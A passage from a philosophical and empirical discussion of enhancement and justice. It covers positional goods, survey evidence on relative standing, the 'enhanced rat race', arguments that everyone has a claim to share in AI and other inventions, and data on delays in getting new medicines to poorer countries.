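Cass accepts that growth can sometimes help the worse off more than equality would, and adds that a government can weaken the link between a person's rank and what the good is worth to them. Brighouse and Swift had already listed drastic ways to do this for education, such as paying everyone the same wage or allocating jobs by lottery. Cass finds it more realistic to require employers to consider only the qualifications a job needs, or to encourage them to value other kinds of experience. In Sweden, for example, politicians can rise through the trade unions without an elite degree.

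Such policies lower k in the formula. For enhancement, a government could stop employers from asking applicants for genetic scores, or make sure that people in ordinary jobs have good healthcare and pensions, so that they lose less by not getting the best jobs. Employers would still notice who learns faster, so k would fall but not to zero.

Cass calls education and wealth "position-sensitive" because their value depends on rank but could depend on it less. Other goods are "position-defined", meaning they consist in having a certain rank. Freiman tells of the soprano Maria Callas, who insisted that opera houses pay her one dollar more than their next-highest-paid singer. No increase in singers' pay could have given a second soprano what Callas wanted. Likewise, if the Olympics gave every runner a gold medal, the medals would no longer show who had won.

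For Cass, the most important position-defined good is civic status, people's rank as citizens. Equal civic status has three parts. People need a suitable share of certain goods, such as basic liberties, education and healthcare. They must receive these goods because they are equals, not as charity or a reward. And everyone must know this. Suppose two societies distribute the same goods equally, but in one of them nobody knows what anyone else has. People have equal status only in the society where the equality is public knowledge.

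The convergence thesis is strongest here, because a government cannot produce more first-class citizenship. If some citizens rank above others, the only way to raise those below is to end the ranking, so even someone who cares only about the worse off would have to favour equality.

But this argument does not show that everyone must have the same memory or lifespan. Cass allows great differences in esteem between citizens with the same civic status, such as a famous athlete and everyone else. Protecting civic status from an enhanced minority would require limits on what people can gain through enhancement, such as political power, but might not require limits on enhancement itself.

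### Ten people and three jobs

Tyssedal disputes the second step of the convergence thesis, arguing that taking a positional good from those who have the most of it need not help anyone. Imagine ten people and three attractive jobs, which go to the three people with the most education. If a government cuts the education of the top three but leaves them ahead of the rest, they still get the jobs. If it reduces everyone to the level of the least educated, employers will have to fill the three jobs by some other criterion, which may favour the same three people.

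Under Hirsch's definition, the positional goods are the jobs people want, because their supply is nearly fixed. Education is only a means of getting one. Calling education itself the positional good makes it seem that reducing one person's education must make everyone else's more valuable.

Tyssedal considers the reply that a new method of selection would at least give people at the bottom some chance, but dismisses this benefit as too small to matter. That seems too quick, because if employers drew lots, each of the seven people who previously had no chance would have a 30% chance of a good job. If employers hired their friends' children instead, the seven might be no better off. Real employers also make mistakes and look at more than education, so a narrower gap could sometimes let the fourth-ranked person beat the third, even if the order stayed the same.

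Whether a prioritarian would count the lottery as an improvement depends on how they treat risk. The final result is the same as before, with three people in good jobs and seven without, but the lottery improves the prospects of seven people. Tyssedal's argument therefore refutes the claim that levelling down a positional good always benefits those with less, but it does not show that levelling down never benefits them.

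The example separates two effects of a memory drug. In the contest for the three jobs, the drug can only change who wins. If it also makes the winners better at their work, other people may benefit, and the number of good jobs may grow. The convergence thesis is plausible to the extent that a capability gain affects only who wins such contests.

### What surveys show about relative standing

Researchers have tried to measure how much people care about their position by asking them to choose between two imaginary worlds. In the mid-1990s, Sara Solnick and David Hemenway put twelve such questions to 257 staff, faculty and students at Harvard's School of Public Health. In one world, respondents had twice as much of something, such as income, as other people. In the other, they had twice as much as in the first world but less than everyone else. According to Harvard Magazine, 48% chose the lower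 income to stay ahead. Because the respondents all came from one school, the survey is weak evidence about the general public.

Behringer, Endres and van Treeck (2024), in *Revisiting Positional Choice*, put similar questions to 1,552 people in Germany. Respondents could choose to earn 3,000 euros a month while others earned 2,000, choose to earn 4,000 while others earned 6,000, or state no preference. The lower income that kept them ahead of others was chosen by 32.8%. The share choosing the relative advantage was almost as high for a child's IQ, and lower for leisure time (25.3%) and debt (16.4%). A child's IQ was the only item for which more people chose the relative advantage than the absolute one.

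The answers seem to reflect real concern about standing. Behringer and colleagues also asked people how often they compared themselves with others. Those who did so more often were more likely to choose the relative advantage on every item except debt. The link was strongest for income and a child's IQ, and it held for both after the researchers controlled for satisfaction with income and free time, views about hard work and worries about the environment.

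No item in the German survey covered a person's own health. The nearest evidence comes from a random sample of Swedes. Carlsson, Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson found that income and cars were highly positional, on average, while leisure and car safety were not, according to an abstract quoted in the blog post *Mea Culpa*. Like health, car safety protects its owner's life, and most people want it even if their neighbours have more.

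*Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* argues that the answers to such surveys depend on how researchers structure the questions and on what respondents know, and that people's actual choices show more interest in real income than in relative income. A more important limit for the convergence thesis is that the surveys measure whether people want to be ahead, but a person can lose a job to a cleverer rival without caring about rank. Someone who chose the higher IQ for their child over the higher rank might still find that the child could not get into medical school.

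### Which capability gains are positional

A longer healthy life is among the least positional gains. Ten more years without dementia are worth having even if everyone else gets twenty. Tyssedal notes that spending on health follows the pattern Frank expects of nonpositional goods. Health also helps people compete, as Brighouse and Swift point out, but in most lives this is a small part of its value.

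However, long life could have indirect positional effects. Senior posts are scarce in Hirsch's sense, so if judges and professors stayed healthy and in office until 120, younger people would wait decades longer for their turn. This delay would arise even if everyone received the same treatment, and a retirement age would address it better than a ban on the treatment.

Height is close to the opposite extreme. Extra height may help a person to be noticed or to play basketball, but only if others are shorter. If every child grew five centimetres taller, nobody would stand out more, and everyone would need more food and longer beds. Height is not purely positional, since a very short person may struggle to reach shelves or drive an ordinary car. Treatment benefits them even if they don't become taller than anyone else.

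Cognitive ability is partly a positional good. Better memory and reasoning help people enjoy books, manage an illness and avoid fraud, and these benefits don't shrink when others think better too. The same abilities also help people compete for university places and promotions. The German answers on children's IQ suggest that parents care a lot about this competitive advantage.

Embryo selection combines these cases, since the companies that sell it offer scores for disease, height and intelligence together. Choosing an embryo with a lower risk of type 2 diabetes makes nobody else less healthy. Choosing one for height gives the child an advantage mainly at the expense of other children. Part of the benefit of choosing for intelligence would disappear if every family did it. Test publishers set the average IQ at 100, so if every child gained the 5 points that one outside analysis estimated,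 the average would still be 100 once publishers updated the tests. Children might think a little better, but they would rank as before, and each family would have spent thousands of dollars. Parents may still feel they have to pay, as in Bognar's Hawk-Dove game when the social costs are moderate.

Whether one person's gain from an AI tool lowers another's depends on what the tool is for. A tutor that teaches a student algebra helps that student even if every classmate has the same tutor. A tool that polishes job applications mostly changes who gets the interview. If every applicant uses it, employers learn less from the applications and may rely more on interviews, personal contacts or paid trial work. Poorer applicants could lose out at first if they cannot afford the best tool, and again once everyone uses it if they have fewer contacts.

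Whether one student's gain from using AI to prepare for an exam lowers another's result depends on the exam's passing rule. If everyone who scores 60% passes, it does not. If only the top tenth get a place, a student who moves up the ranking pushes someone else down. An examiner could therefore make the same tool less positional by replacing the quota with a pass mark. For medical schools, this would also mean paying for more places, since the limited supply causes the fierce competition.

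### Network effects and the "enhanced rat race"

The philosopher Allen Buchanan argues that the debate about enhancement pays too much attention to competition. A telephone becomes more useful as more people own one, which economists call a network effect. Buchanan thinks many enhancements would work the same way, because people who are more productive individually can also achieve more together. Anomaly and Jones (2020), in *Cognitive Enhancement and Network Effects*, quote the claim that "any enhancement that increases human productivity will tend to have network effects". In Bognar's game, a network effect corresponds to a negative social cost c.

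Anomaly and Jones support the claim partly with experiments on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do best together if both cooperate, but each is tempted to cheat. When the same two people play repeatedly, cooperating can be the better choice, because a player who cheats may face retaliation later. In a 2019 study, students took an IQ test and returned on another day to play the game. The researchers paired students with above-average scores together and those with below-average scores together, without telling them. The higher-scoring pairs were far more likely to cooperate in every round. All four experiments that examined a pair's average IQ found a positive link with cooperation, and the link was statistically significant in three.

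These studies suggest that clever people cooperate well with other clever people. They do not test whether raising someone's intelligence makes that person more cooperative, and they provide little evidence about pairs of more and less clever people. Those pairs matter most if only some people can afford enhancement, because the cooperative gains might then stay within the enhanced group.

The same doubt applies to Anomaly and Jones's evidence from the workplace. They cite the economist Michael Kremer's theory that in complex industries one mistake can ruin a whole product, so firms do best by putting their most skilled workers together. This makes skilled colleagues more valuable to one another, but it also gives firms a reason to leave everyone else out. Anomaly and Jones also suggest that if people could form new communities and set the rules for newcomers, they might cluster even more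 by intelligence, which would concentrate the benefits further.

Anomaly and Jones argue that intelligence benefits whole societies, noting that countries with higher average test scores tend to have less corruption and better economic institutions, even after researchers allow for other factors. This is weak evidence for the effect of enhancement, because the influence may run the other way. Good governments pay for schools and healthcare, which raise test scores. Anomaly and Jones also expect the benefits to continue only up to some threshold, and concede that genetic enhancement might become positional, with falling returns and rising costs.

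*Enhancement and Obsolescence* (Sparrow, 2015) describes an "enhanced rat race" in which competition would outweigh such benefits. If enhancements improved as quickly as consumer electronics, a five-year-old enhancement would be clumsy and a ten-year-old one almost useless. People can replace an old phone, but they cannot go back and select a different embryo, and implants or surgery may also be hard to undo. Each generation would be at its peak for two or three years in its early twenties, compared with perhaps twenty or thirty years now, and then spend decades losing out to younger people with better enhancements.

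Most earlier writers on rat races worried about people who chase a higher rank. Sparrow's version can arise even if nobody cares about rank. Parents might choose an enhancement only because they want their child to have a good memory, and the child would still have to compete with better-equipped people born five years later. Longer life would make this worse by adding years of being obsolete. People might also regret their choices and envy those who waited. A person who relied on an implant instead of learning to read could even be worse off once it was outdated than someone who never had one.

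Sparrow argues that universal access would not solve the problem, because the government would have to update everyone's enhancements every few years, and some cannot be updated. It may therefore be rational to want an enhancement if it is on sale, but to prefer that nobody could buy it. Sparrow concludes that a majority could be justified in restricting such enhancements, but does not say that any particular one should be restricted.

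Veit (2018), in *Cognitive Enhancement and the Threat of Inequality*, is less worried about competition. Veit mentions the concern that people would have to enhance themselves just to stay competitive, but replies that a society in which everyone was enhanced could still be richer and more productive. Veit also suggests that banks might lend money for enhancements that raise earnings, as they do for education, and that employers might pay for them. But loans would leave poorer people paying interest on something richer people had bought outright, and if the advantage were mainly positional, borrowers would still owe the money after everyone else had caught up.

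Sparrow accepts that network effects might outweigh the harms of obsolescence for some enhancements. But people with different generations of an enhancement might be unable to benefit from one another, much as owners of old devices cannot run new software. Even if people were richer overall, they might feel worse off, because those in wealthy countries seem to care as much about their relative position as about having more.

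The rat race is a realistic danger only if a capability gain improves rapidly and people cannot update the version they have. No gain now on sale clearly meets both conditions. AI tools improve quickly, but users can switch to a newer one in minutes. Embryo selection cannot be updated, but its effect on intelligence is small and uncertain, so a child born in 2031 is unlikely to have a large advantage over one born in 2026. If the scores used to select embryos became much more predictive within a few years, Sparrow's argument would apply to embryo selection, both for families who could afford the test and for those who could not.

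## Whether everyone has a claim to share in an invention

Egalitarians, prioritarians and sufficientarians all assume that people have some claim to a share of a capability gain. A company that has developed one might reply that it owes nobody anything. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) contrasts two inventions. The Chamberlens, a family of surgeons and midwives in England, kept the design of the obstetric forceps secret for generations. The carmaker Volvo patented the modern seat belt but let every other manufacturer use the design. Volvo is easy to praise, but whether the Chamberlens did anything wrong depends on whether women in labour elsewhere had a claim to the forceps.

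Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technologies such as AI. People must be able to use the benefit, though it may reach them indirectly, for example through a hospital or a share of the profits. In their view, inventors may receive more than other people but have no right to keep the whole benefit, and more important considerations can override the entitlement. They offer five separate arguments, so someone who rejects one can still accept the conclusion. Gabriel works at Google DeepMind, an AI developer that would itself owe a share.

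### Human rights

People have rights to goods such as health and education. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that if people can no longer secure these goods without a certain technology, they have a claim to the technology too. International law also supports such a claim. Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which Utrecht University's *Article 27* reproduces, gives everyone the right "to share in scientific advancement and its benefits". A later treaty, the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, contains a similar right. In *General comment No. 25* (2020), the UN committee that monitors the treaty counts vaccines and technological instruments among the benefits. It says states should ensure equal access to the applications of science, particularly when people need them to enjoy other rights.

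A company can object that these duties fall on states, since the treaty binds states to work towards the right as far as their resources allow. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that when states fail, the duty may pass to whoever is most able to help. They add that on some accounts of human rights, everyone has duties from the start, though companies and individuals have discretion over how to fulfil them. The reply is most convincing when one company controls something nobody else can supply, and weaker when a rich government could buy the drug but has chosen not to.

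Under this argument, people have a capped claim, which ends once their basic needs or rights are met. Someone whose memory is already good has no human right to a better one, at least today. But like some sufficientarian thresholds, the cap can rise as new technology changes what a decent life includes. The legal right may also reach further than the moral argument. Article 27 does not limit sharing to people whose other rights are unfulfilled, and the committee wrote "particularly", not "only".

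### Beneficence

Beneficence is the duty to do good for others. Act consequentialists think people must always bring about the best overall result, so they would require an inventor to spread a beneficial technology as widely as needed to achieve it. Critics find this far too demanding. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh therefore rely on a weaker principle, that we ought to do something extraordinarily good if it requires little sacrifice from us.

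The obvious difficulty is that advanced technology is expensive. An AI company may spend billions on a model, and a drug company has to recover the cost of its failures as well as its successes. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that we should judge the cost relative to the good the technology would do, which could be immense if it transforms lives. They acknowledge that the philosopher Richard Miller disagrees, holding that the absolute cost to the giver always matters. Part of the disagreement disappears if we separate the cost of inventing something from the cost of sharing it afterwards. The Chamberlens would have lost some business by explaining the forceps to other midwives, but they had already borne the cost of inventing them.

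The resulting claim covers any benefit a technology can bring, even after people's basic needs are met, though it is stronger when need is severe.

### The luck of birth

A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times more likely to die before age five than one born in a high-income country. No child chooses where to be born. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh extend luck egalitarianism across borders and conclude that fortunate people have some responsibility to improve the chances of the less fortunate, including by sharing technology.

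The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* (2013) presents a case against the view that unchosen inequality is unjust in itself. In its example, the world is already perfectly just, and then the lost island of Atlantis rises from the sea. Every Atlantean owns a few diamonds, which make them much richer than the average person. If the view is right, the world has become unjust, and the Atlanteans must share their diamonds with people they have never dealt with. Many philosophers find this hard to believe. They think inequality matters only among people who already have some relationship, such as living under the same government.

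The philosopher Simon Caney would reply with a case like Parfit's world divided by the Atlantic. Two people in separate societies have the same abilities and needs and work equally hard, but one is rich and the other extremely poor. Caney cannot see what entitles the luckier person to more. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh say that defenders of fairness may stand by this judgement, and add that luck need not be the only source of duties. The choice of diamonds also helps the objector, because nobody's life goes badly without a diamond. If the Atlanteans arrived with a cure for dementia, many more people would think they should share it, though beneficence could explain that reaction just as well as fairness does.

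Another objection is that people could send money instead of sharing technology. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that large enough transfers are not happening, and that access to technologies such as electricity has done much to determine which countries prosper. On their view, the claim to share in technology is again open-ended, because it lasts as long as birthplace shapes people's prospects, even if nobody is badly off.

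### The shared stock of knowledge

Inventors build on what others have discovered. Modern AI depends on binary logic that goes back to the mathematicians Leibniz and Boole, and developers train their models on text that millions of people wrote. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh conclude from this that people who take from a shared scientific enterprise should give something back to it, and that everyone who contributes to it today, including miners, teachers and taxpayers, should receive a fair return.

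In *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) denied that people owe anything for benefits they never asked for. In his example, neighbours take turns running a public address system that plays music and tells stories. Nozick thinks that when your turn comes, you have no duty to give up a day, even if you have enjoyed listening. By the same reasoning, a chemist born into a world full of published science owes nothing for it.

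Gabriel and Kasirzadeh point out that AI developers do much more than overhear the music, since they collect public knowledge on an industrial scale and make money from it. The example also concerns whether others may force you to contribute, so you might owe something in fairness even if they may not force you. Both points are good, though the first applies less to a small laboratory that relies on textbooks than to a company that copies much of the internet.

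A harder problem is that some people, such as young children and people on remote islands, may not have contributed to AI's development. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh say that nobody could trace who contributed what, so the best practical policy is to ensure that everyone benefits. They also mention Thomas Paine's view that humanity owns the earth's natural resources in common and may charge for their use. Without that view, the argument gives a practical reason to include everyone but does not show that each person has earned a share. A claim based on contribution can go beyond basic needs, but the size of the contribution presumably limits it.

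### Global economic institutions

Rawls applied principles of justice to the institutions that shape people's lives within a society. *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (Gabriel 2022) argues that AI systems used in decisions about bail, credit and welfare now belong among those institutions, so they must work to the advantage of the worst-off. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that principles of justice also apply to the world economy, because poor countries cannot easily opt out of the trade rules, treaties and sanctions that govern it. They argue that the current world economy fails even modest versions of these principles. Hunger affects 650 million people, and 150 million children are stunted. Companies that benefit from this system and have the power to help share the responsibility for correcting it.

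Rawls himself rejected the worldwide extension. He held that well-governed peoples have a duty to help societies that are too poor or too badly run to sustain decent institutions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this duty as having "a target and a cutoff point". It ends once every society can sustain such institutions, and after that some may be far richer than others without injustice. Rawls thought a country's wealth depended mainly on its political culture and institutions, and that making one people compensate another would disrespect the choices each had made. Critics reply that people in undemocratic countries had no hand in those choices.

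Thomas Nagel argued in 2005 that a state owes its citizens a justification for the inequalities it creates, because it imposes its laws by force and in their name. He holds that no such authority exists between countries, so claims of justice do not arise there. He still thinks we have a humanitarian duty to help people who are starving.

Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel respond that countries have little choice about joining the World Trade Organization, since staying out would mean losing access to markets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds this inconclusive, because if trade rules harm poor countries, the right remedy may be to change the rules, and it is hard to see why equal shares would follow.

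Rawls therefore limits the size of foreigners' claims, while Nagel denies that they have any claim of justice. This makes little practical difference to many patients. Both views would support giving a cheap cure for a deadly disease to a country that cannot afford it. Neither would give people in a stable, moderately poor country a claim to memory enhancement just because people in richer countries had it.

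The economic argument supports an open-ended claim if Rawls's domestic principles should apply to the whole world, as the philosopher Charles Beitz has argued, but a capped one if countries owe one another only a decent minimum.

### Which patterns the arguments support

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh conclude that everyone is owed something significant, but they do not say how much or how it should be distributed. Their arguments suggest different answers, and most of the connections drawn below between arguments and answers are inferences from what they say.

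The human rights argument comes closest to sufficientarianism, because both are satisfied once people reach a certain level. If that level is 40 in the four-policy example, the worst-off group has no further claim on this ground once targeted provision raises it to 45. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Global Justice*, Sahebi and Formosa (2025) reach a similar standard by a different argument. They judge AI's effects on poorer countries by whether people can reach threshold levels of ten capabilities, including bodily health, practical reason and control over their environment.

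The argument from birthplace points towards equality, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh themselves describe it as a form of luck egalitarianism. But unfairness alone does not establish a claim to benefit from the technology. Someone who cared only about unchosen inequality would rather withhold the treatment from everyone than allow its open sale, which is the levelling-down problem. The argument also needs the premise that the remedy should help the people who are worse off.

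Beneficence can support different principles. Act consequentialists want the greatest total benefit, which in the example means open sale, even though open sale does almost nothing for the worst-off group. That is hardly the "something significant" that Gabriel and Kasirzadeh say everyone is owed. Their weaker principle fits better with prioritarianism, since they allow that urgent need strengthens a claim, though they do not endorse giving people extra weight just because they are worse off.

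The argument from shared knowledge supports none of these patterns. If people deserve a return on what they put in, those who contributed most should get most, and many of them are already well off. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh quote the philosopher John Broome's view that stronger claims should be satisfied more, but weaker claims must still be satisfied to some degree. On this view every contributor gets a share, but it could be small. Their five arguments therefore imply that a company may not keep everything, but they leave open most of what egalitarians, prioritarians and sufficientarians dispute.

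### What the inventor is entitled to

Nozick's theory of property is the main challenge to the idea that people have a claim to share in an invention. He imagines a medical researcher who makes a drug from easily available chemicals and refuses to sell it except on his terms. In Nozick's view this wrongs no one, because other people can still get the chemicals and are no worse off than if the researcher had never made the drug. Nozick contrasts the researcher with someone who owns the only water hole in a desert after the others have dried up. That owner may not charge whatever he likes, because others would have had water if the hole had stayed unowned.

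On this view the Chamberlens were free to keep their secret, and the company in the four-policy example may sell its treatment at any price or withhold it. Nozick would also object to taxing people to pay for the universal basic version, because he thought a legitimate state should do little beyond protecting people's rights. A company could share its gains voluntarily, but nobody could demand that it do so.

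Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that owning an invention is different from owning yourself. An exclusive right to an invention obliges everyone else not to copy it, and they doubt that one person's labour can create such an obligation for the whole world. This counts against patents, but it counts less against the researcher who refuses to sell his drug, because he doesn't need to stop anyone from copying it if nobody else knows how to make it. To show that he must share it, one has to appeal to something like rights or beneficence.

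Libertarians disagree about patents. *A Point So Fundamental* (Lehto, 2026) describes views ranging from that of Lysander Spooner, a 19th-century writer who wanted patents to last forever, to that of Stephan Kinsella, who rejects them because ideas are not scarce. Under Kinsella's view, the Chamberlens could keep their design secret but could not stop a rival who had worked it out from using it.

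Nozick took a position in between. He thought an inventor's patent should not bind anyone who invents the same thing independently. Since people rarely invent something independently once they know about it, he proposed that patents last roughly as long as someone else would have taken to make the discovery. Lehto finds this somewhat ad hoc. If several companies with similar AI models would have found the same molecule within two years, the patent would last about two years under Nozick's rule, instead of the usual twenty.

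Nozick's theory also requires that people acquired their property justly or have since made up for past wrongs. Lewis and Usmani (2025), in *The Libertarian Case Against Property*, estimate that the reparations due for American slavery alone would call the world's entire wealth into question. Even if the true figure is far lower, an AI company that appeals to Nozick would have to consider where its investors' money came from.

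A more modest view is that inventors deserve a reward, which limits other people's claims without denying them. The second paragraph of Article 27, right after the one on sharing, protects authors' "moral and material interests" in their scientific work. *Codifying the human right to science* (Schabas, 2023) reproduces an earlier draft, from December 1945, that gave everyone a right to share in the benefits of inventions on terms that allowed inventors "a fair return". The draft also included a warning against using patents to create monopolies that kept people from those benefits. The UN committee similarly distinguishes the human right of creators from most legal entitlements in intellectual property systems. A company therefore cannot assume that Article 27 protects every patent just because it protects inventors.

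### The incentive to invent

Even someone who thinks inventors deserve nothing special may worry about mandatory sharing, because companies may not develop treatments that governments will force them to give away.

The four-policy example shows how much this matters. Suppose the company is certain to develop its treatment if it can sell it freely, but will develop it only with probability q if it must offer everyone the universal basic version. If the company gives up, the result is the same as withholding. The worst-off group's expected gain is 15q points under the requirement and 1 point under open sale, so it does better under the requirement if q is above 1/15, or about 7%. The middle group does better under the requirement only if q is above 83%. The best-off group always does better under open sale.

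The principles allow different amounts of risk. Someone who considers only the worst-off group's expected score would accept the requirement at any q above 7%. A prioritarian who adds up −1/w would accept it only if q were above about 37%, and one who uses log w only if q were above about 71%. Someone who maximises the total would never accept it, because it gives a lower total even when q is 1. The worry about incentives therefore changes what a principle recommends, but it does not show that anyone lacks a claim.

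A government could also avoid much of the risk by paying the company for the universal version, or by letting it charge the best-off group more for an advanced one. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh favour arrangements that share the benefits while giving developers a fair return, and accept that ordinary sales can be enough if the price does not keep many people from buying. Economists disagree on the empirical question of how large the return must be. Lehto quotes the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner, who wrote in 2005 that economists did not know whether the existing system of intellectual property did more good than harm. Volvo gave up the exclusive use of one profitable invention and went on making cars, but a company whose only product is a new drug might not survive the same decision.

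## How fast new medicines reached poorer countries and poorer people

A company that sells a capability gain to the rich could answer many of its critics if the price soon fell and everybody got it. Mobile phones, the usual example, began as a luxury for business executives, and many people in very poor countries now own one. The philosopher Allen Buchanan, who expects enhancements to have network effects, has argued that enhancement need not remain a privilege of the rich, though he also thinks institutions should step in when a valuable innovation spreads too slowly. If capability gains do spread quickly, the choice between open sale and a universal basic version matters only for the next few years.

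Data on medicines test this claim better than single examples do, because people remember the inventions that spread. Researchers have recorded when hundreds of drugs first went on sale in dozens of countries, including drugs that never came into wide use.

### Drugs that arrived late or never

*Patents, Price Controls, and Access to New Drugs* (2005), by the economist Jean Lanjouw, was the first systematic analysis of drug launches to include poor countries. It covered all launches in 68 countries between 1982 and 2002. Any given country had fewer than half of the new drugs on sale worldwide, and those that were available often arrived six or seven years after reaching another country.

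Lanjouw died later that year, and two colleagues rebuilt the data and finished the project. *Patents and the Global Diffusion of New Drugs*, by Cockburn, Lanjouw and Schankerman, covers 642 drugs that first went on sale between 1983 and 2002, in up to 76 countries. The launch lag is the time between the first sale of a drug's active ingredient anywhere and its first sale in a given country, whether as a brand or a generic copy. For lovastatin, a best-selling cholesterol drug, the lag in Egypt was twelve years.

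Half of the drugs reached no more than 18 countries during the period, and 23% reached three or fewer. The researchers adjusted their lag estimates because companies had not yet had time to launch the newest drugs everywhere.

| Countries | New drugs on sale within 10 years | Years until a quarter were on sale | FDA-approved drugs on sale within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | 27% | 9.0 | 34% |
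| Middle income | 39% | 4.1 | 50% |
| High income | 47% | 2.0 | 61% |

Some of the missing launches did patients little harm, because a country may already have a similar drug or hardly anyone there may have the disease. Even the United States, Germany and Britain each got only about 60% of the drugs. But the gap between rich and poor countries is just as wide for drugs that met the FDA's strict standards.

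The phone example leaves out the cost of entering each market. By the time a drug is on sale in Boston, its maker has already paid to develop it, so that expense no longer affects whether to sell it in Egypt. The decision depends on the cost of getting approval there, setting up distribution, informing doctors and persuading insurers to cover it. A company stays out if it expects to earn less than those costs, even if the pills cost almost nothing to make. A generic manufacturer that arrived first would face most of the same costs.

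Cockburn and colleagues also found that among countries with similar average incomes, drugs arrived sooner in the more unequal ones. They think this is probably because unequal countries have a wealthy elite who can afford the drugs. *Disparity in New Cancer Drug Launches Worldwide* (2024) reports the same pattern for cancer drugs. So a launch may mean only that a country's richest patients can buy the drug.

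### What patents and price controls did

Governments can influence how long their citizens wait for new drugs. The table gives two of the researchers' estimates of how many years a typical low-income country would take to get a quarter of new drugs under each of three sets of laws. In the table, a long patent lasts at least 18 years from the application and covers the drug itself, not just a way of making it.

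| Laws | Simple comparison | Adjusted for why countries chose their laws |
|---|---|---|
| No patents or price controls | 8.9 years | 8.9 years |
| Long patents, no price controls | 6.1 years | 2.7 years |
| Price controls, no patents | 11.4 years | 19.8 years |

Long patents brought new drugs to market sooner. A long patent gives a company time to recover the cost of entering the market. Short patents made no difference, probably because about ten years pass between applying for a patent and winning approval to sell. Results were similar when high-income countries were left out. Price controls reduce what a company can expect to earn, and across all countries they cancelled most of the time that long patents saved.

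The two estimates differ because it is hard to tell what causes what. Drug companies may lobby hardest for patents where they already expect good profits, which would overstate the effect of patents. Or a government may pass a strong patent law and not enforce it, which would understate the effect. The simple comparison adjusts for differences in population, income, health spending, age and the quality of public administration, but not for either of these possibilities.

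The researchers tried two remedies. First, they compared each country only with itself before and after its laws changed, so that its permanent features could not explain the result. Price controls still delayed launches and long patents on drugs still sped them up, but long patents on manufacturing methods now seemed to slow launches, which is hard to explain. The researchers distrusted this method because a country's unmeasured features may also change over time.

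Their second remedy was instrumental variables, a technique that uses outside factors that influence a policy and affect the outcome only through that policy. They chose political factors, such as how hard it is for a government to change policy and whether the ruling party leans left or right. This produced the larger effects in the right-hand column. It is doubtful that these factors meet the condition, because a left-leaning government might also spend more on public clinics, which could itself affect launches. The evidence that patents speed up launches and price controls delay them is fairly strong, because it does not depend on one method, but the size of the effects is much less certain.

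Policies that bring a drug sooner also tend to make it more expensive, and Cockburn and colleagues did not estimate whether patients gain overall, so this evidence does not show that poor countries should adopt long patents and let companies set prices. They cite one study of India that found patents raised prices by only 3% to 6%, possibly because the government could impose price controls. Another, covering 59 countries, found that patented drugs sold in larger quantities and cost modestly more, with a smaller price difference in poorer countries.

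If an official capped the price of a memory drug to narrow gaps in access, poorer citizens would benefit once it was on sale, but the whole country might wait longer for it than its neighbours.

### Launches since 2002

*Low- and middle-income countries experienced delays accessing new essential medicines, 1982–2024* (Wouters and Kuha, 2024) covers 119 drugs that the World Health Organization (WHO) now lists as essential. The median lag before these drugs became available was 2.7 years in high-income countries, 4.5 in upper-middle-income countries, 6.9 in lower-middle-income countries and 8.0 in low-income countries. The gap between richer and poorer countries stayed about the same over four decades.

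All the drugs studied proved valuable enough to make the WHO's list of essential medicines, which should have favoured an optimistic result. *Timing of launches of essential medicines across the world* (Kuha, 2025), a presentation of the same data, includes a favourable example in simvastatin, a cholesterol drug grouped with its close alternatives. It first went on sale in the United States in 1987, and half of the markets studied had it within 2.2 years. Bangladesh, the last of them, got it in 1999. By the end of the study, 87% of all possible launches had happened. Kuha's figures imply that doubling a country's income per person raises its chance of getting a given drug in any month by about a third. The study left out drugs for HIV, tuberculosis, malaria, Ebola and neglected tropical diseases, so it doesn't cover diseases that have attracted special international efforts.

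The gap between rich and poorer countries in access to new cancer drugs has grown. *Disparities in availability of new cancer drugs worldwide* (Li, Ka and Chen, 2024) covered 568 drugs that went on sale between 1990 and 2022. According to BMJ Group's *Gap between rich and poor nations has widened over three decades*, the average high-income country received 0.5 new cancer drugs a year in the early 1990s and 8.7 in 2022. The average rose from 0.1 to 1.5 in upper-middle-income countries and stayed close to zero in poorer ones. Measured as a ratio, the gap between high-income and upper-middle-income countries grew slightly, from about five times as many drugs to almost six times as many, but the absolute difference grew much more, from 0.4 drugs a year to 7.2.

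Figures for delays can be misleading because they leave out products that never arrive. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Global disparities in regulatory approval of prophylactic vaccines, 2005–2024*, found a median delay of 213 days in high-income countries and 471 in low-income ones. But they recorded only nine approvals in low-income countries over the two decades, against 2,668 in high-income countries. The true gap in approvals is smaller, because the database relies on companies' reports, which may be incomplete for poorer countries, and it counts an approval by the European Union's regulator once for every member state. About two-thirds of the 416 vaccines were approved in only one country, but many of these were new brands or updated strains, so other countries may have had something equivalent.

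Some patients never get a drug they helped to test. The Yale bioethicist Jennifer Miller's *Most Ex-U.S. Countries Can't Access The Medicines They Help Study* (2025) examined drugs that the FDA approved between 2015 and 2018. Of the 144 tested outside the United States, 24% were approved within five years in every country that hosted their trials. In that time, 82% of tested drugs were approved in Western Europe and 28% in Africa. The median wait after FDA approval was 4 months in Western Europe and 40 months in Africa. Even someone who thinks people deserve only a return on what they contributed should object, because the African volunteers took the same risks as the European ones.

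Health Policy Watch's *Pharmaceutical industry's medicine access efforts stall in poor nations, watchdog finds* reports that most drugmakers have a policy of deciding where to seek approval based on where they ran trials, and that few trials take place in low-income countries. Miller's sample contained only three drugs tested in a low-income country. The policy gives companies a practical reason to leave the poorest countries until last, and Miller's figures show that hosting a trial does not guarantee approval.

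The best evidence for optimism comes from Europe. Büssgen and Stargardt (2022), in *Changes in launch delay and availability of pharmaceuticals in 30 European markets*, found that average launch delays fell from 37.2 months in 2000 to 11.8 in 2017. Part of that fall may be temporary, since the slowest launches of the newest drugs may not have happened yet. The fall still suggests that delays can shrink a great deal, but these countries are mostly rich and many share a regulator.

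### From launch to use

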